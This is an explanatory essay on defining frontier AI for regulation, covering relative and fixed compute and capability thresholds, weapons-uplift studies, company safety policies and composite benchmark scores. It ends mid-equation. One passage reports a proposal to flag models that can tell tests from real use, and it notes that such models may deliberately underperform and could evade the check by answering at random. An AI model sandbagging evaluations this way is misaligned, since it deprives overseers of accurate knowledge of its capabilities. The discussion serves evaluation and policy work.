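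Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent auditors inspect the leading AI companies. They define frontier AI as any general-purpose model or system whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. They recommend a basic audit for frontier AI generally and, as a near-term goal, a deeper one for the companies closest to the state of the art.

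If developers released their best models immediately, the Forum's rule and the auditing rule would cover almost the same models, because a model that beats last year's best is less than a year behind. The rules cover different models when companies keep their best ones unreleased. Suppose the best score on some capability scale rises by one point a month. The best public model now scores 112, and the best one that has been in wide use for a year scores 100. A new model that scores 103 is on the frontier by either rule. But if a company has an unreleased model that scores 118, and that counts as the state of the art, a model a year behind would score 106. The new model would then fall outside the auditing paper's definition but still meet the Forum's, which ignores models that few people have used.

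The length of the window also determines whether the law covers models that anyone can download. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best of these models on Epoch's index of cyber capabilities and matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. A 12-month window on that index would include GLM-5.3, but a six-month window would exclude every downloadable model, even though safeguards are hardest to add to these models later.

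However, when progress speeds up, the same 12-month rule covers models much further behind the leader in capability, because models improve more in a year.

### A tenth of the largest training run

A frontier-connected threshold applies the same idea to compute. If M is the compute of the largest training run so far, the law covers every new run above M/10. Since the test depends only on the number of operations, a developer that knows M can work out before training whether the law will cover its run.

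How many months of progress a factor of ten represents depends on how fast the largest run grows. If it multiplies by g every year, the window is

ln 10 / ln g

years long. At Epoch AI's 4.6-fold growth this comes to 1.5 years, somewhat more than the Forum's 12 months. Growth may be slower, though. Epoch AI also found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the largest runs grew at that pace, the window would stretch to 2.5 years.

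The factor of ten has no special justification. At 4.6-fold annual growth, a legislature that wanted to match the Forum's year would set the line at M/4.6. A larger factor protects better against mistakes about M but covers more models that are no longer at the frontier.

### How many models each kind of line would cover

Kumar and Manning published a forecast in April 2025 that compares fixed and relative compute thresholds. They used data from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch AI's dataset of notable models. For 2024 to 2028, they built scenarios for how new models would be distributed by training compute, then counted the models above each threshold.

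"Trends in Frontier AI Model Count: A Forecast to 2028" forecasts between 103 and 306 models trained with more than 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 trained with more than 10^26. The forecast number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest training run hardly changes, with a median of 14 to 16 a year. This is the strongest numerical argument for a threshold tied to the largest run, because a regulator could hire staff for about 15 new models a year and expect that number to hold.

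The counts for the fixed thresholds are running totals, while the count for the relative definition is annual, so the contrast looks larger than it is. Fifteen models a year from 2025 to 2028 makes 60, which is within the range for the fixed 10^26 threshold. If the law keeps applying to a model after the frontier has moved on, the regulator's total caseload also grows under the relative definition, but by a steady number each year instead of a rising one.

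Epoch AI published its own projections a month later. The group first estimates the size of each year's largest training run by multiplying the money spent on the computing cluster, the computing speed that a dollar buys and the length of the run. In its median scenario, spending triples every year, price-performance improves 1.3-fold and runs get about 13% longer. Together, these rounded figures give annual growth of about 4.4-fold, close to the historical rate of 4.6-fold.

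The group next estimates how the year's models are distributed below the largest run. It starts with the pattern from 2010 to 2024, in which a few models used nearly as much compute as the largest and many more used a small fraction of it. It adjusts this pattern to fit an assumed number of models within a factor of ten of the largest run. It then estimates how many notable models developers will release in total, draws that many from the distribution, and counts those above each threshold.

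Epoch AI ran the calculation for three scenarios. In the conservative one, companies finish the clusters already under construction and then stop increasing their spending. In the aggressive one, investors pay for a trillion-dollar cluster because they expect AI to automate much of the economy.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
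| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, within a factor of ten of the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Total above 10^26 by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Epoch AI's median scenario has 80 models above 10^26 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. Epoch expects growth to accelerate but stay slower than exponential, so its figure for the end of 2028 would be roughly 140 to 155, at the top of Kumar and Manning's range or slightly above it. The two forecasts use the same dataset, so they are not independent evidence.

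The two forecasts agree less about how many models a frontier-connected threshold would cover. Epoch AI's median of 11 models in 2030 assumes growth of 11% a year, which would put the 2028 figure at about nine, well below Kumar and Manning's 14 to 16. More importantly, Epoch AI's method assumes this number rather than deriving it, so the figure isn't evidence that the number will stay small. The historical trend behind the assumption is weak, with a median of three models a year. In the aggressive scenario, with 56 models near the frontier in one year, a frontier-connected threshold would do little to reduce a regulator's workload.

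That scenario is hard to believe because it would need so much power. The group calculated that training all those models would take about 700 gigawatts in 2030, while the forecasts it consulted centred on about 100 gigawatts for all uses of AI. The median scenario would need about 50 gigawatts.

Epoch AI also tested its method on past data. Using only data up to 2022, it predicted how many new models would exceed each of four high compute levels in 2024, and missed by five models on average. With data up to 2019, before the first large language models, the average miss was 8.5. These results are decent for counts of dozens of models, but errors of this size matter more for a frontier-connected threshold, where the annual count may be about ten. The test also left out the method's investment forecast and instead extended the past trend in compute directly.

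The dataset also leaves out models that the public doesn't know about, and it is less complete below the frontier. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 operations, but considered only 156 of them notable. The dataset also counts each large training run once. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 by further training its earlier model V3, and the dataset treats the two as one model, so a law that counted them separately would cover more models.

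Epoch AI's list from around mid-2025 includes 33 models at or above 10^25, and 22 more that might belong there. The 33 came from 12 developers, already near the upper end of the 5 to 15 providers that the chairs of the EU code had in mind. Only two, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10^26, and Epoch labelled the Opus 4 figure speculative.

Many of the other figures are also indirect. When a developer published too little information, Epoch AI often estimated a model's compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute was known. In tests on models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method tends to overestimate the compute of an efficient model, because good scores look like the result of a large training run. Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models suggests that this bias matters a good deal.

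It also suggests that the forecasts for 10^26 are too high, as does the scale of the largest runs. Extending Grok-3's compute at 4.6-fold annual growth gives about 6.6 × 10^27 operations by November 2026, but David Sacks put the leading models at roughly 10^27 that month. His figure is a rough one from a policy debate, and there is no complete count of models above 10^26 to check the forecasts against. If compute has grown more slowly and efficiency faster than the forecasters assumed, the American threshold will cover fewer models than they expected and miss more of the capable ones. Missing capable models would then be a stronger reason to abandon a fixed threshold than covering too many.

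### What a developer can know about its rivals

Under a fixed threshold, a developer needs to know only about its own model. A relative definition makes a developer's duties depend on competitors' models too, and competitors keep their plans secret. A company could spend months training a model without knowing whether the frontier will have moved by the time it finishes.

This objection is weaker than it first appears, because a surprise from a rival usually raises the line. If a competitor turns out to have a better model, the company may escape duties it had prepared for, in which case it has wasted some effort but broken no rule. The dangerous mistake is to overestimate the frontier, because a company that relied on too high an estimate of M could wrongly conclude that its own run was too small for the law to cover. If Anthropic is right, outsiders made this mistake with Claude.

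A legislature can reduce the problem by basing the line on public facts. The AI Act's definition refers to capabilities "recorded" in the most advanced models, which arguably leaves out capabilities that nobody outside a company has seen. The Forum's rule goes further by comparing a new model with models that have been in wide use for 12 months. A company that starts a six-month training run today can look up every model its own will have to beat when the run ends, because those models are already in wide use. It still has to predict how well its own model will score.

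If the line is set in compute, a regulator that receives reports of large training runs could publish the current value of M/10 every few months without naming the developer of the largest run. Developers would then follow the published figure, so a rival's secret run couldn't change their duties until the next announcement. A company planning a training run would probably want the line to stay fixed between announcements.

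| Definition | What sets the line | Effect of a rival's unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 3(64) | Capabilities recorded in the most advanced models | Probably none until someone outside the company records them |
| Frontier Model Forum | The best model in wide use for at least 12 months | None until a year after wide release |
| Brundage and colleagues | The state of the art, minus one year | Raises the line if unreleased models count |
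| Frontier-connected threshold | One tenth of the largest known training run | Raises the line once the run becomes known |

Unreleased models raise a further difficulty when they are far ahead of public ones. If they set the threshold, a company could release its second-best model free of duties because its best, still unreleased, had raised the threshold. But if unreleased models don't count, the law may not cover the most capable models in existence, which a company can use for its own research and a thief can steal. Brundage and colleagues warn that models can cause harm without ever reaching outside customers, and they want audits to include internal use.

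The solution is to base the threshold on public models and apply it to all models, released or not. The Forum's definition already does this, since it compares new models with widely deployed ones but doesn't require the new model to be deployed. The AI Act does it only partly, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The European Commission does count a model as on the market if the provider uses it internally for processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that only helps a laboratory's own staff develop the next one might meet neither condition.

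### When one run moves the line for everyone

The most serious weakness of a frontier-connected threshold is that a single developer can raise it. By Epoch AI's estimates, the largest training run before xAI's Grok-3 was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 operations, so a rule covering new models within a factor of ten of the largest run would have set the threshold at 5 × 10^24. Grok-3's release would have raised the threshold to 4.6 × 10^25, about nine times higher. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, each at 3.8 × 10^25, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 3.6 × 10^25, would then have fallen below it.

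Those three models had not changed. Some of the estimates could also be wrong by a factor of two, so GPT-4o may have been above the new line. That uncertainty is a problem when a factor of 1.2 decides whether a company has duties under the rule.

A simple reply is that a covered model should stay covered, so that a new record changes the threshold only for later models. This would have kept GPT-4o inside the law, and it addresses the concern that a model can remain dangerous after the frontier has passed it. It would not have brought in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released a week after Grok-3, because that model's training compute, which Epoch AI estimates at 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, would have been below the threshold from the start.

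Ranking models reduces the effect of any one run. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* counts a model as frontier if it was among the top ten by training compute when it was released. One enormous run takes a single place, whether it is twice or a hundred times the size of the next. But a top ten always has ten members. If only three companies were each training one frontier model, the other seven places would go to much smaller models, and a developer with several large runs could fill many of the places.

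A relative compute threshold also has the main defect of a fixed one. If the largest training runs now use about 10^27 operations, as Sacks's figure implies, a factor-of-ten rule would set the threshold at 10^26, the same as in the American laws, so it would miss the same Claude models. It would also rise further whenever a competitor used more compute, even if Anthropic kept improving its models without using more.

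The Forum's rule avoids this by comparing performance. A huge training run has no effect unless it produces an excellent model, and even then the effect is delayed by a year. Like any capability test, however, the rule gives late notice.

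## A fixed level of dangerous capability

Under a relative definition, a law can stop covering a model just because better models have appeared. The case for a fixed capability level is that the harm a model can do doesn't depend on how it ranks against other models. If a model can guide someone with an ordinary science degree through making a weapon that could kill thousands of people, it can still do that after a stronger model comes out. It may also be easier to get by then, since prices fall and some developers let anyone download their models.

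Product safety law often sets fixed limits. Bommasani and colleagues cite the American limit on lead in children's products, which is 100 parts per million in any part a child can reach. A toy that exceeds this limit is illegal even if competitors sell toys with more lead.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), a paper from UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, warns against judging a new model only by comparison with models already available. Suppose a rule allowed any model that raised a novice's chance of building a weapon by less than five percentage points over the best existing model. Ten successive releases that each added three points would all be legal, and together they would raise the chance by 30 points. The paper's main concern is downloadable models, which a developer can't recall.

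### Three years under two rules

An example with invented numbers shows how the two kinds of rule differ. Suppose a single score measures how much help a model could give an attacker, and models become dangerous at 120. The best model scores 100 in the first year, 130 in the second and 160 in the third. The fixed rule covers every model that scores at least 120, while the relative rule covers every model within 20 points of the best one.

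| | Year 1 (best model: 100) | Year 2 (best model: 130) | Year 3 (best model: 160) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed line | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Relative line | 80 | 110 | 140 |
| Dangerous model scoring 125 | Does not exist yet | Both rules cover it | Only the fixed rule covers it |
| Harmless model scoring 115 | Does not exist yet | Only the relative rule covers it | Neither rule covers it |
| Harmless model scoring 100 | Only the relative rule covers it | Neither rule covers it | Neither rule covers it |

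In the third year, the relative rule stops covering the model that scores 125, although the model is as dangerous as before. Keeping the duties on models already covered would still leave out a new model with the same score that another company releases that year. If the relative rule covered only models that match the leader, it would never cover the model scoring 125.

The fixed rule covers no harmless models in any of the three years, while the relative rule covers one in the first year and another in the second. A supporter of relative definitions could answer that nobody knew in the first year that a model scoring 100 was harmless, and that people find this out by testing the leading models.

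The example also favors the fixed rule by assuming that the score measures danger. A model might reach 130 on a general capability score because it is excellent at mathematics and programming, even if it knows little biology. The fixed rule would then impose duties meant for weapons risks on that model indefinitely, whereas the relative rule would stop covering it in the third year. A fixed level works best when the test measures the dangerous ability itself.

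### From a threat to a pass mark

To set a fixed level of dangerous capability in law, a legislature has to name a threat, choose a task to represent it, design a test and set a pass mark. It also needs a standard for elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and further training that testers use to bring out what a model can do.

Nobody can safely test directly whether a model helps a novice make a known pathogen, for example, so testers use substitute tasks, such as writing a plan for experts to grade or carrying out similar laboratory steps with a harmless virus. A common test is an uplift study, in which one group uses only the internet and another also has the model. The uplift is the difference between their results.

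Raman and colleagues at Berkeley suggest treating a model's risk as intolerable if, at any stage of an attack, the model raises the attacker's chance of success, or the accuracy or completeness of the attack plan, by 25 percentage points. Where testers compare novices with experts instead, the threshold is halfway between their scores, provided that this is at least 10 points above the novices' unaided score. If novices score 20 without the model and experts score 60, a model that raises the novices' score to 40 reaches the threshold. Anthropic's red line at the time was full expert level, and Raman and colleagues chose a lower threshold to leave a margin of safety.

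The law also has to deal with statistical uncertainty. Suppose a study finds an average uplift of 15 points, with a plausible range from 2 to 28. The average is below the 25-point threshold, but the top of the range is above it. Raman and colleagues would then ask for a larger study, and a statute would have to settle who pays for it and whether the developer may release the model in the meantime.

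For elicitation, they want testers to have a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. Testers should also be able to give it tools and fine-tune it on specialist material. These steps matter most for downloadable models, because anyone with a copy can train the refusals away.

### What the companies have written

Leading developers already use capability levels in their own safety policies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains this choice by comparing AI with aviation, where regulators can set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have data on past failures. AI developers have no comparable record, so they can't estimate risk reliably. Capability is easier to measure than risk, and it is a closer indicator of risk than training compute.

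Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The higher threshold concerns novel weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches this threshold if it can replace the world-leading specialists, perhaps a few hundred people, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic measures this against a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so the baseline doesn't rise as newer models spread.

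Raman and colleagues also summarise the frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by 2024. At the lowest of OpenAI's levels, a model could give faster access to public information about weapons, and at the highest it could plan and carry out a whole attack without human help. Google DeepMind considered only biological attacks in this category and distinguished help for non-experts from help for experts.

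Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is more quantitative. A model reaches it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic would also treat the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubled in speed and automation was the probable cause. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold a year, the combined gain is ninefold a year, and doubling the speed would raise it to 81-fold. Applying the threshold still requires judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic said of an earlier version that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had reached the threshold, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like.

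These policies describe the threat and the task more precisely than the test and the pass mark. Anthropic says it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. A company can work without that detail because its own staff make the decision. Under a statute, two honest testers could disagree about whether a model helps "significantly", and a court would have to decide between them.

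The policies are also voluntary. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic commits to certain protections once its models reach the weapons thresholds, whatever its competitors do. But it only recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely.

### Anthropic's biology decisions in 2026

Anthropic's decisions in 2026 show how hard it is to apply such thresholds when a model is close to one. It treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached the lower weapons threshold but not the higher one. Anthropic called the decision on the higher threshold "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, reached the same two conclusions, again with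 some uncertainty about the higher threshold.

Weaker models could also reach the lower threshold. Anthropic said that Claude Opus 5 was no more capable overall than its best generally available model, Claude Fable 5, but still treated it as having the lower-level weapons capabilities. Anthropic judged that the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 would give limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons, though it was uncertain about this. A model's rank didn't determine whether it reached these thresholds, which is what supporters of fixed levels want.

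MCNAIR's outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, found that the decision about Mythos 5.1 depended mostly on exercises with human participants, in which the model failed to provide good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance. Such evidence may be better than a multiple-choice score, but it is slow to gather and difficult to repeat. Bommasani and colleagues see reproducibility by outsiders as an advantage of capability tests, but that advantage shrinks when a result depends on the opinions of a few specialists.

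The higher threshold changed during the year. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' policies, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that the old wording focused on whether a model could help moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new wording requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic called the change a clarification and adopted it on May 26, 2026, two days before publishing the system card for Claude Opus 4.8.

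The new wording may well describe the danger better. But Anthropic later found that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers, and if the wording had been about help rather than substitution, the decision on that model might have been the opposite. A level written into law would stay the same until a legislature or regulator publicly changed it.

### Novices in a laboratory

A model can do well on tests and still be of little practical use to an attacker. The best evidence on this is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a study of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group had only the internet, while the other also had the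 leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them. In the group with models, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, but a difference of that size could be due to chance. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences for the cloning task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

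Novices gained much more from AI on computer-based biology problems. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly quadrupling the odds of a correct answer. On one coding task, the average score rose from 0.17 to 0.78. On a long-form virology test, however, the models made no clear difference.

Applying the 25-point line to these results shows how much depends on the choice of test.

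| Test | Without models | With models | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory: all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 |
| Laboratory: growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | +13.5 |
| Computer: overall accuracy | about 5% | over 17% | about +12 |
| Computer: one coding task | 0.167 | 0.778 | +61 |

Only the coding task crosses the threshold, and a legislature would still have to decide whether that task counts as a stage of an attack.

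The laboratory trial is weaker evidence of safety than its headline result suggests. Hong and colleagues designed it on the assumption that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with more people than in the internet group completing each step for 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They warn against treating this as a worst case, since both the models and people's skill at using them are improving.

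The trial also shows a weakness in a pass mark counted in percentage points. At the top of the plausible range for the core tasks, the success rate with AI would be 2.62 times the rate without it. That would raise the rate from 6.6% to about 17%, an increase of less than 11 points and well under the 25-point pass mark. Yet few people would be comfortable with a model that more than doubled the number of novices able to make a virus. When almost nobody succeeds without help, the law should also limit the ratio between the two rates.

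Regulators can't repeat an eight-week laboratory trial for every release. Raman and colleagues recommend cheap benchmarks for every model and detailed expert testing for those with worrying scores. Occasional laboratory trials could then show whether those scores still overstate what novices can do in practice.

### Tests that come late or miss an ability

Developers can get warning before a model is finished by testing it during training and setting a warning level below the danger level. An early version of Anthropic's policy called for a sixfold buffer between the two levels, so that tests would give warning well before further scaling made a model dangerous. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one area to provide that buffer, and that its techniques couldn't confidently predict the distance between the levels. A buffer is still useful, but developers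 can't say exactly how much warning it gives.

Poor elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic's 2024 review also found that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts. A law that relied on companies' own results would reward careless testing, because a lower score brings fewer duties. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered, and many did nothing to comply. A written elicitation standard and outside testers would reduce that problem.

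Models may also recognise that they are being tested and deliberately do badly. Raman and colleagues tentatively propose treating a model as an intolerable risk if it can tell a test from real use at least 60% of the time (guessing would give 50%), unless there is strong evidence that it is aligned. They acknowledge that a deceptive model could defeat this check by answering at random. The rule could also catch models that recognise tests but still do their best.

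Because of these problems, a low score may only mean that the testers failed to find the ability, though a high score on a well-designed test still shows that the model has it. This is a reason to set the legal threshold below the level that is actually dangerous. Raman and colleagues would also require developers to prove that a model is safe, rather than regulators to prove that it is dangerous.

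### When most models are over the line

As training gets cheaper, more models will reach any fixed level. In the invented example, a cheap model might score 60 in the first year, 90 in the second and 120 in the third, and the fixed rule would then cover it. A law written for a handful of companies could eventually apply to most of the industry.

If the level marks a real danger, the law is right to cover every model that reaches it, since a hundred models that can help make a pathogen are harder to control than one. But the duties could become lighter as people learn how to manage the risk. Anthropic suggests that a developer could submit one safety analysis for a broad category of models, and that the rules should spare small developers unnecessary work.

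The objection is stronger once anyone can download dangerous models. Restricting another model of the same ability would then do little to stop an attacker, who could use the others. Raman and colleagues reply that existing risks don't excuse new ones. That is a good reason not to raise the danger level automatically, but it doesn't show that every duty is still worth imposing.

Better defences are a stronger reason to raise the level. If a country could detect an outbreak and produce vaccines much faster, the same help from a model would be less dangerous. Raman and colleagues point out that physical defences against biological and similar weapons often take longer and cost more than software patches against cyberattacks. They suggest that a firm line may be appropriate earlier for those weapons, and a more flexible approach for cyberattacks. Regulators should raise a level when they have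 evidence of better defences, which the release of a more capable model does not provide.

### Safety benchmarks as a second trigger

A law can combine a relative definition with fixed danger levels. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), another study for the Joint Research Centre, proposes putting a model in the EU's systemic-risk class if it has either high general capability or a worrying result on safety benchmarks, which test for specific harms such as helping with cyberattacks or weapons. A model with unremarkable general abilities could then enter the class because of one dangerous ability.

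To limit the cost, Vanschoren would give every general-purpose model a cheap set of capability tests, along with quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Only models that score above a minimum, or are meant for high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis, would normally take the expensive safety tests. This weakens the second trigger, because a small model with specialist training in biology might score below the minimum and never take the biology test. Setting the minimum well below the frontier would make that less likely.

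Safety tests are still immature. Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations and notes that many tests cover very narrow topics or use questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. Tests for cyberattacks are fairly well developed, but tests for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage.

Some safety benchmarks are also unsuitable here because they measure refusals rather than ability. AILuminate, from the industry group MLCommons, tests how well a model resists dangerous requests in 12 categories. A model that refuses every request may still have the dangerous ability, and a weak model may agree to help but give useless advice. For a fixed danger level, the second trigger should therefore test the ability with refusals removed. Refusal tests are better suited to checking a covered model's safeguards.

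Vanschoren suggests that experts update the safety benchmarks about every six months. To keep the danger level fixed, each new benchmark needs a pass mark equivalent to the old one. The experts would have to run both benchmarks on the same models and work out which score on the new one matches the old pass mark.

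## Turning many benchmark scores into one legal measure

A test for weapons skills can be narrow, but the EU AI Act's main definition compares models on their capabilities in general, and no single benchmark covers all of those. In an October 2025 study for the Joint Research Centre, Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed combining several benchmark scores into one capability score and comparing it with the score of a reference model chosen by the authority. The study presents their own opinion, not the Commission's position.

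### Choosing the benchmarks

The proposal lists six benchmarks. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, with ten answer options per question instead of four. GPQA-diamond has science questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour. MATH-level-5 contains the hardest of five levels of mathematics problems, and HumanEval consists of short programming tasks. SWE-Bench Verified and MLE-Bench test whether a model can use tools to do longer jobs in software and machine learning. Those two are expensive to run, so developers would run only a sample of the tasks, such as 50 of the 500 in SWE-Bench Verified.

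To join the list, a benchmark should be well known, public and different enough from the others to widen the range of skills. It should require no more than about $1,000, or three days of one skilled person's time. It must also not be saturated, which Hobbhahn and colleagues define as the three best models scoring within one percentage point of the maximum.

### Finding the weights

The weights come from principal component analysis, a standard statistical method for replacing several related measurements with fewer. On a graph with each model as a point, mathematics scores on one axis and programming scores on the other, the points form a long, thin cloud because models that are good at one are usually good at the other. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest, and a model's position along it gives a single score that keeps as much as possible of the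 difference between models. With four benchmarks the cloud has four dimensions, but the calculation is the same.

Here is a small example with invented scores.

| | Knowledge | Science | Maths | Coding | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 30 | 20 | 60 | −2.68 |
| Model B | 60 | 40 | 40 | 80 | −0.49 |
| Model C | 70 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 0.49 |
| Model D | 80 | 60 | 80 | 90 | 2.68 |
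| Average | 65 | 45 | 50 | 75 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 11.2 | 11.2 | 22.4 | 11.2 | |
| Weight | 0.514 | 0.514 | 0.514 | 0.455 | |

The calculation first puts the benchmarks on a common scale. It subtracts the benchmark's average from each score, then divides the result by the benchmark's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. Model C is 0.447 standard deviations above average in knowledge, science and maths, and 0.447 below average in coding. The maths scores are twice as spread out as the others, so one point in maths counts half as much.

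The method then finds the weights that make the combined score vary as much as possible from model to model. The squares of the weights must add up to one, because otherwise scaling up the weights would always increase the variation. Coding gets a slightly smaller weight because models B and C swap places on it. Model C's combined score is three times 0.447 × 0.514, minus 0.447 × 0.455, which is 0.49. The combined score captures 93% of the variation in the table.

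The weights depend only on how closely scores on the different benchmarks correlate. A benchmark whose scores were uncorrelated with the others would get a weight of zero, even if it tested the skill that worried the legislature most.

For their real example, Hobbhahn and colleagues ran 33 models on the first four benchmarks. The first component captured 69% of the variation, less than in the invented case. Each benchmark contributed between 23% and 26%, so a plain average would have ranked the models in nearly the same order. The researchers suggest a version of this average as a simpler alternative, and a regulator explaining the measure to a court might well prefer it.

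### Drawing the line at a reference model

Once the weights and averages are known, the whole procedure reduces to one line of arithmetic, with each benchmark score entered as a fraction between 0 and 1:

Score = 2.60P + 3.27G + 2.30M + 1.98H − 5.25

P, G, M and H stand for the model's scores on MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval. The numbers come from the 33 models that Hobbhahn and colleagues tested.

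The study uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as its reference model. GPT-4o scores 0.99, so any model that scores at least 0.99 would count as having high-impact capabilities.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Score | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.792 | 0.662 | 0.952 | 0.970 | 3.11 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.763 | 0.551 | 0.662 | 0.884 | 1.83 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 0.735 | 0.439 | 0.476 | 0.902 | 0.99 | Yes (reference) |
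| Mistral Large | 0.697 | 0.419 | 0.556 | 0.866 | 0.94 | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.499 | 0.071 | 0.265 | 0.226 | −2.66 | No |

For GPT-4o, the formula gives 1.91 + 1.44 + 1.09 + 1.79 − 5.25 = 0.98. This is just below GPT-4o's own line because the printed weights are rounded, so a statute would need to state the weights to more decimal places.

Mistral Large falls 0.05 below the line. Four more correct answers among the 198 questions in GPQA-diamond would have put it above the line. To see how much such small differences matter, Hobbhahn and colleagues added random errors to every benchmark score and ranked the models again. The errors were typically 2.5 percentage points, and only 9 of the 528 pairs of models changed order. Removing any one benchmark changed the order of 18 to 23 pairs.

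Those results are more reassuring about the overall ranking than about which models fall above the line. Errors of 2.5 points on each benchmark shift the combined score by about 0.13, more than twice the gap between Mistral Large and GPT-4o. If the line stayed fixed, Mistral Large would have about a one-in-three chance of scoring above it on a noisy run. Under the proposal, most benchmarks would be run three times, which reduces the noise but doesn't remove it.

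The result for DeepSeek-R1 is a worse problem. R1 is a further-trained version of V3, yet it is near the bottom of the table while V3 is well inside the definition. R1 kept running out of tokens before it gave an answer. The study acknowledges that this part of its test was broken and that a real version would have to be far more rigorous. The table also lists Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, at 73.3% on MATH-level-5, slightly above OpenAI's o1-preview. That score can't be right, and it may be one of the few missing scores that the study estimated.

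If the authority keeps GPT-4o as the reference model, this method produces a fixed definition, because the threshold stays at GPT-4o's level however good later models become. If the authority regularly replaces the reference with a newer model, the definition is relative and the threshold follows the frontier. In the study's data, nine of the 33 models are at or above GPT-4o, but only two would be at or above o1-preview.

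Hobbhahn and colleagues lean towards the relative version because the Act refers to the most advanced models. They recommend reviewing the benchmarks and the line every six months, and by July 2025 they already considered o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 a more realistic reference. The authority would place the line between the weakest model it regards as among the most advanced and the strongest one it doesn't. The authority must therefore first judge for itself whether a few models are among the most advanced, and the formula then applies that judgement consistently to new ones.

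To keep the definition fixed, the authority must also keep the same reference model and recalculate its score whenever the benchmarks change. Zero on this scale is the average of the models in the table. If the authority recalculated the weights with a stronger set of models, GPT-4o's score would fall, and a threshold left at 0.99 would be above GPT-4o's new score.

That requires someone to be able to run the old model, and companies retire models quickly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study of how reliably models do simple tasks, used Gemini 3.5 Flash to help select its questions in the summer of 2026. By the time the researchers tested models on the finished exam, Google had withdrawn Gemini 3.5 Flash and was redirecting requests to its successor. A regulator could avoid this problem by choosing a downloadable reference model or by requiring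 the developer to keep a working copy.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The formula above needs a score on every benchmark. In practice most models have taken only some of them, and old models have rarely taken new tests. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index handles this with item response theory, a method from education that compares students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation:

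Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

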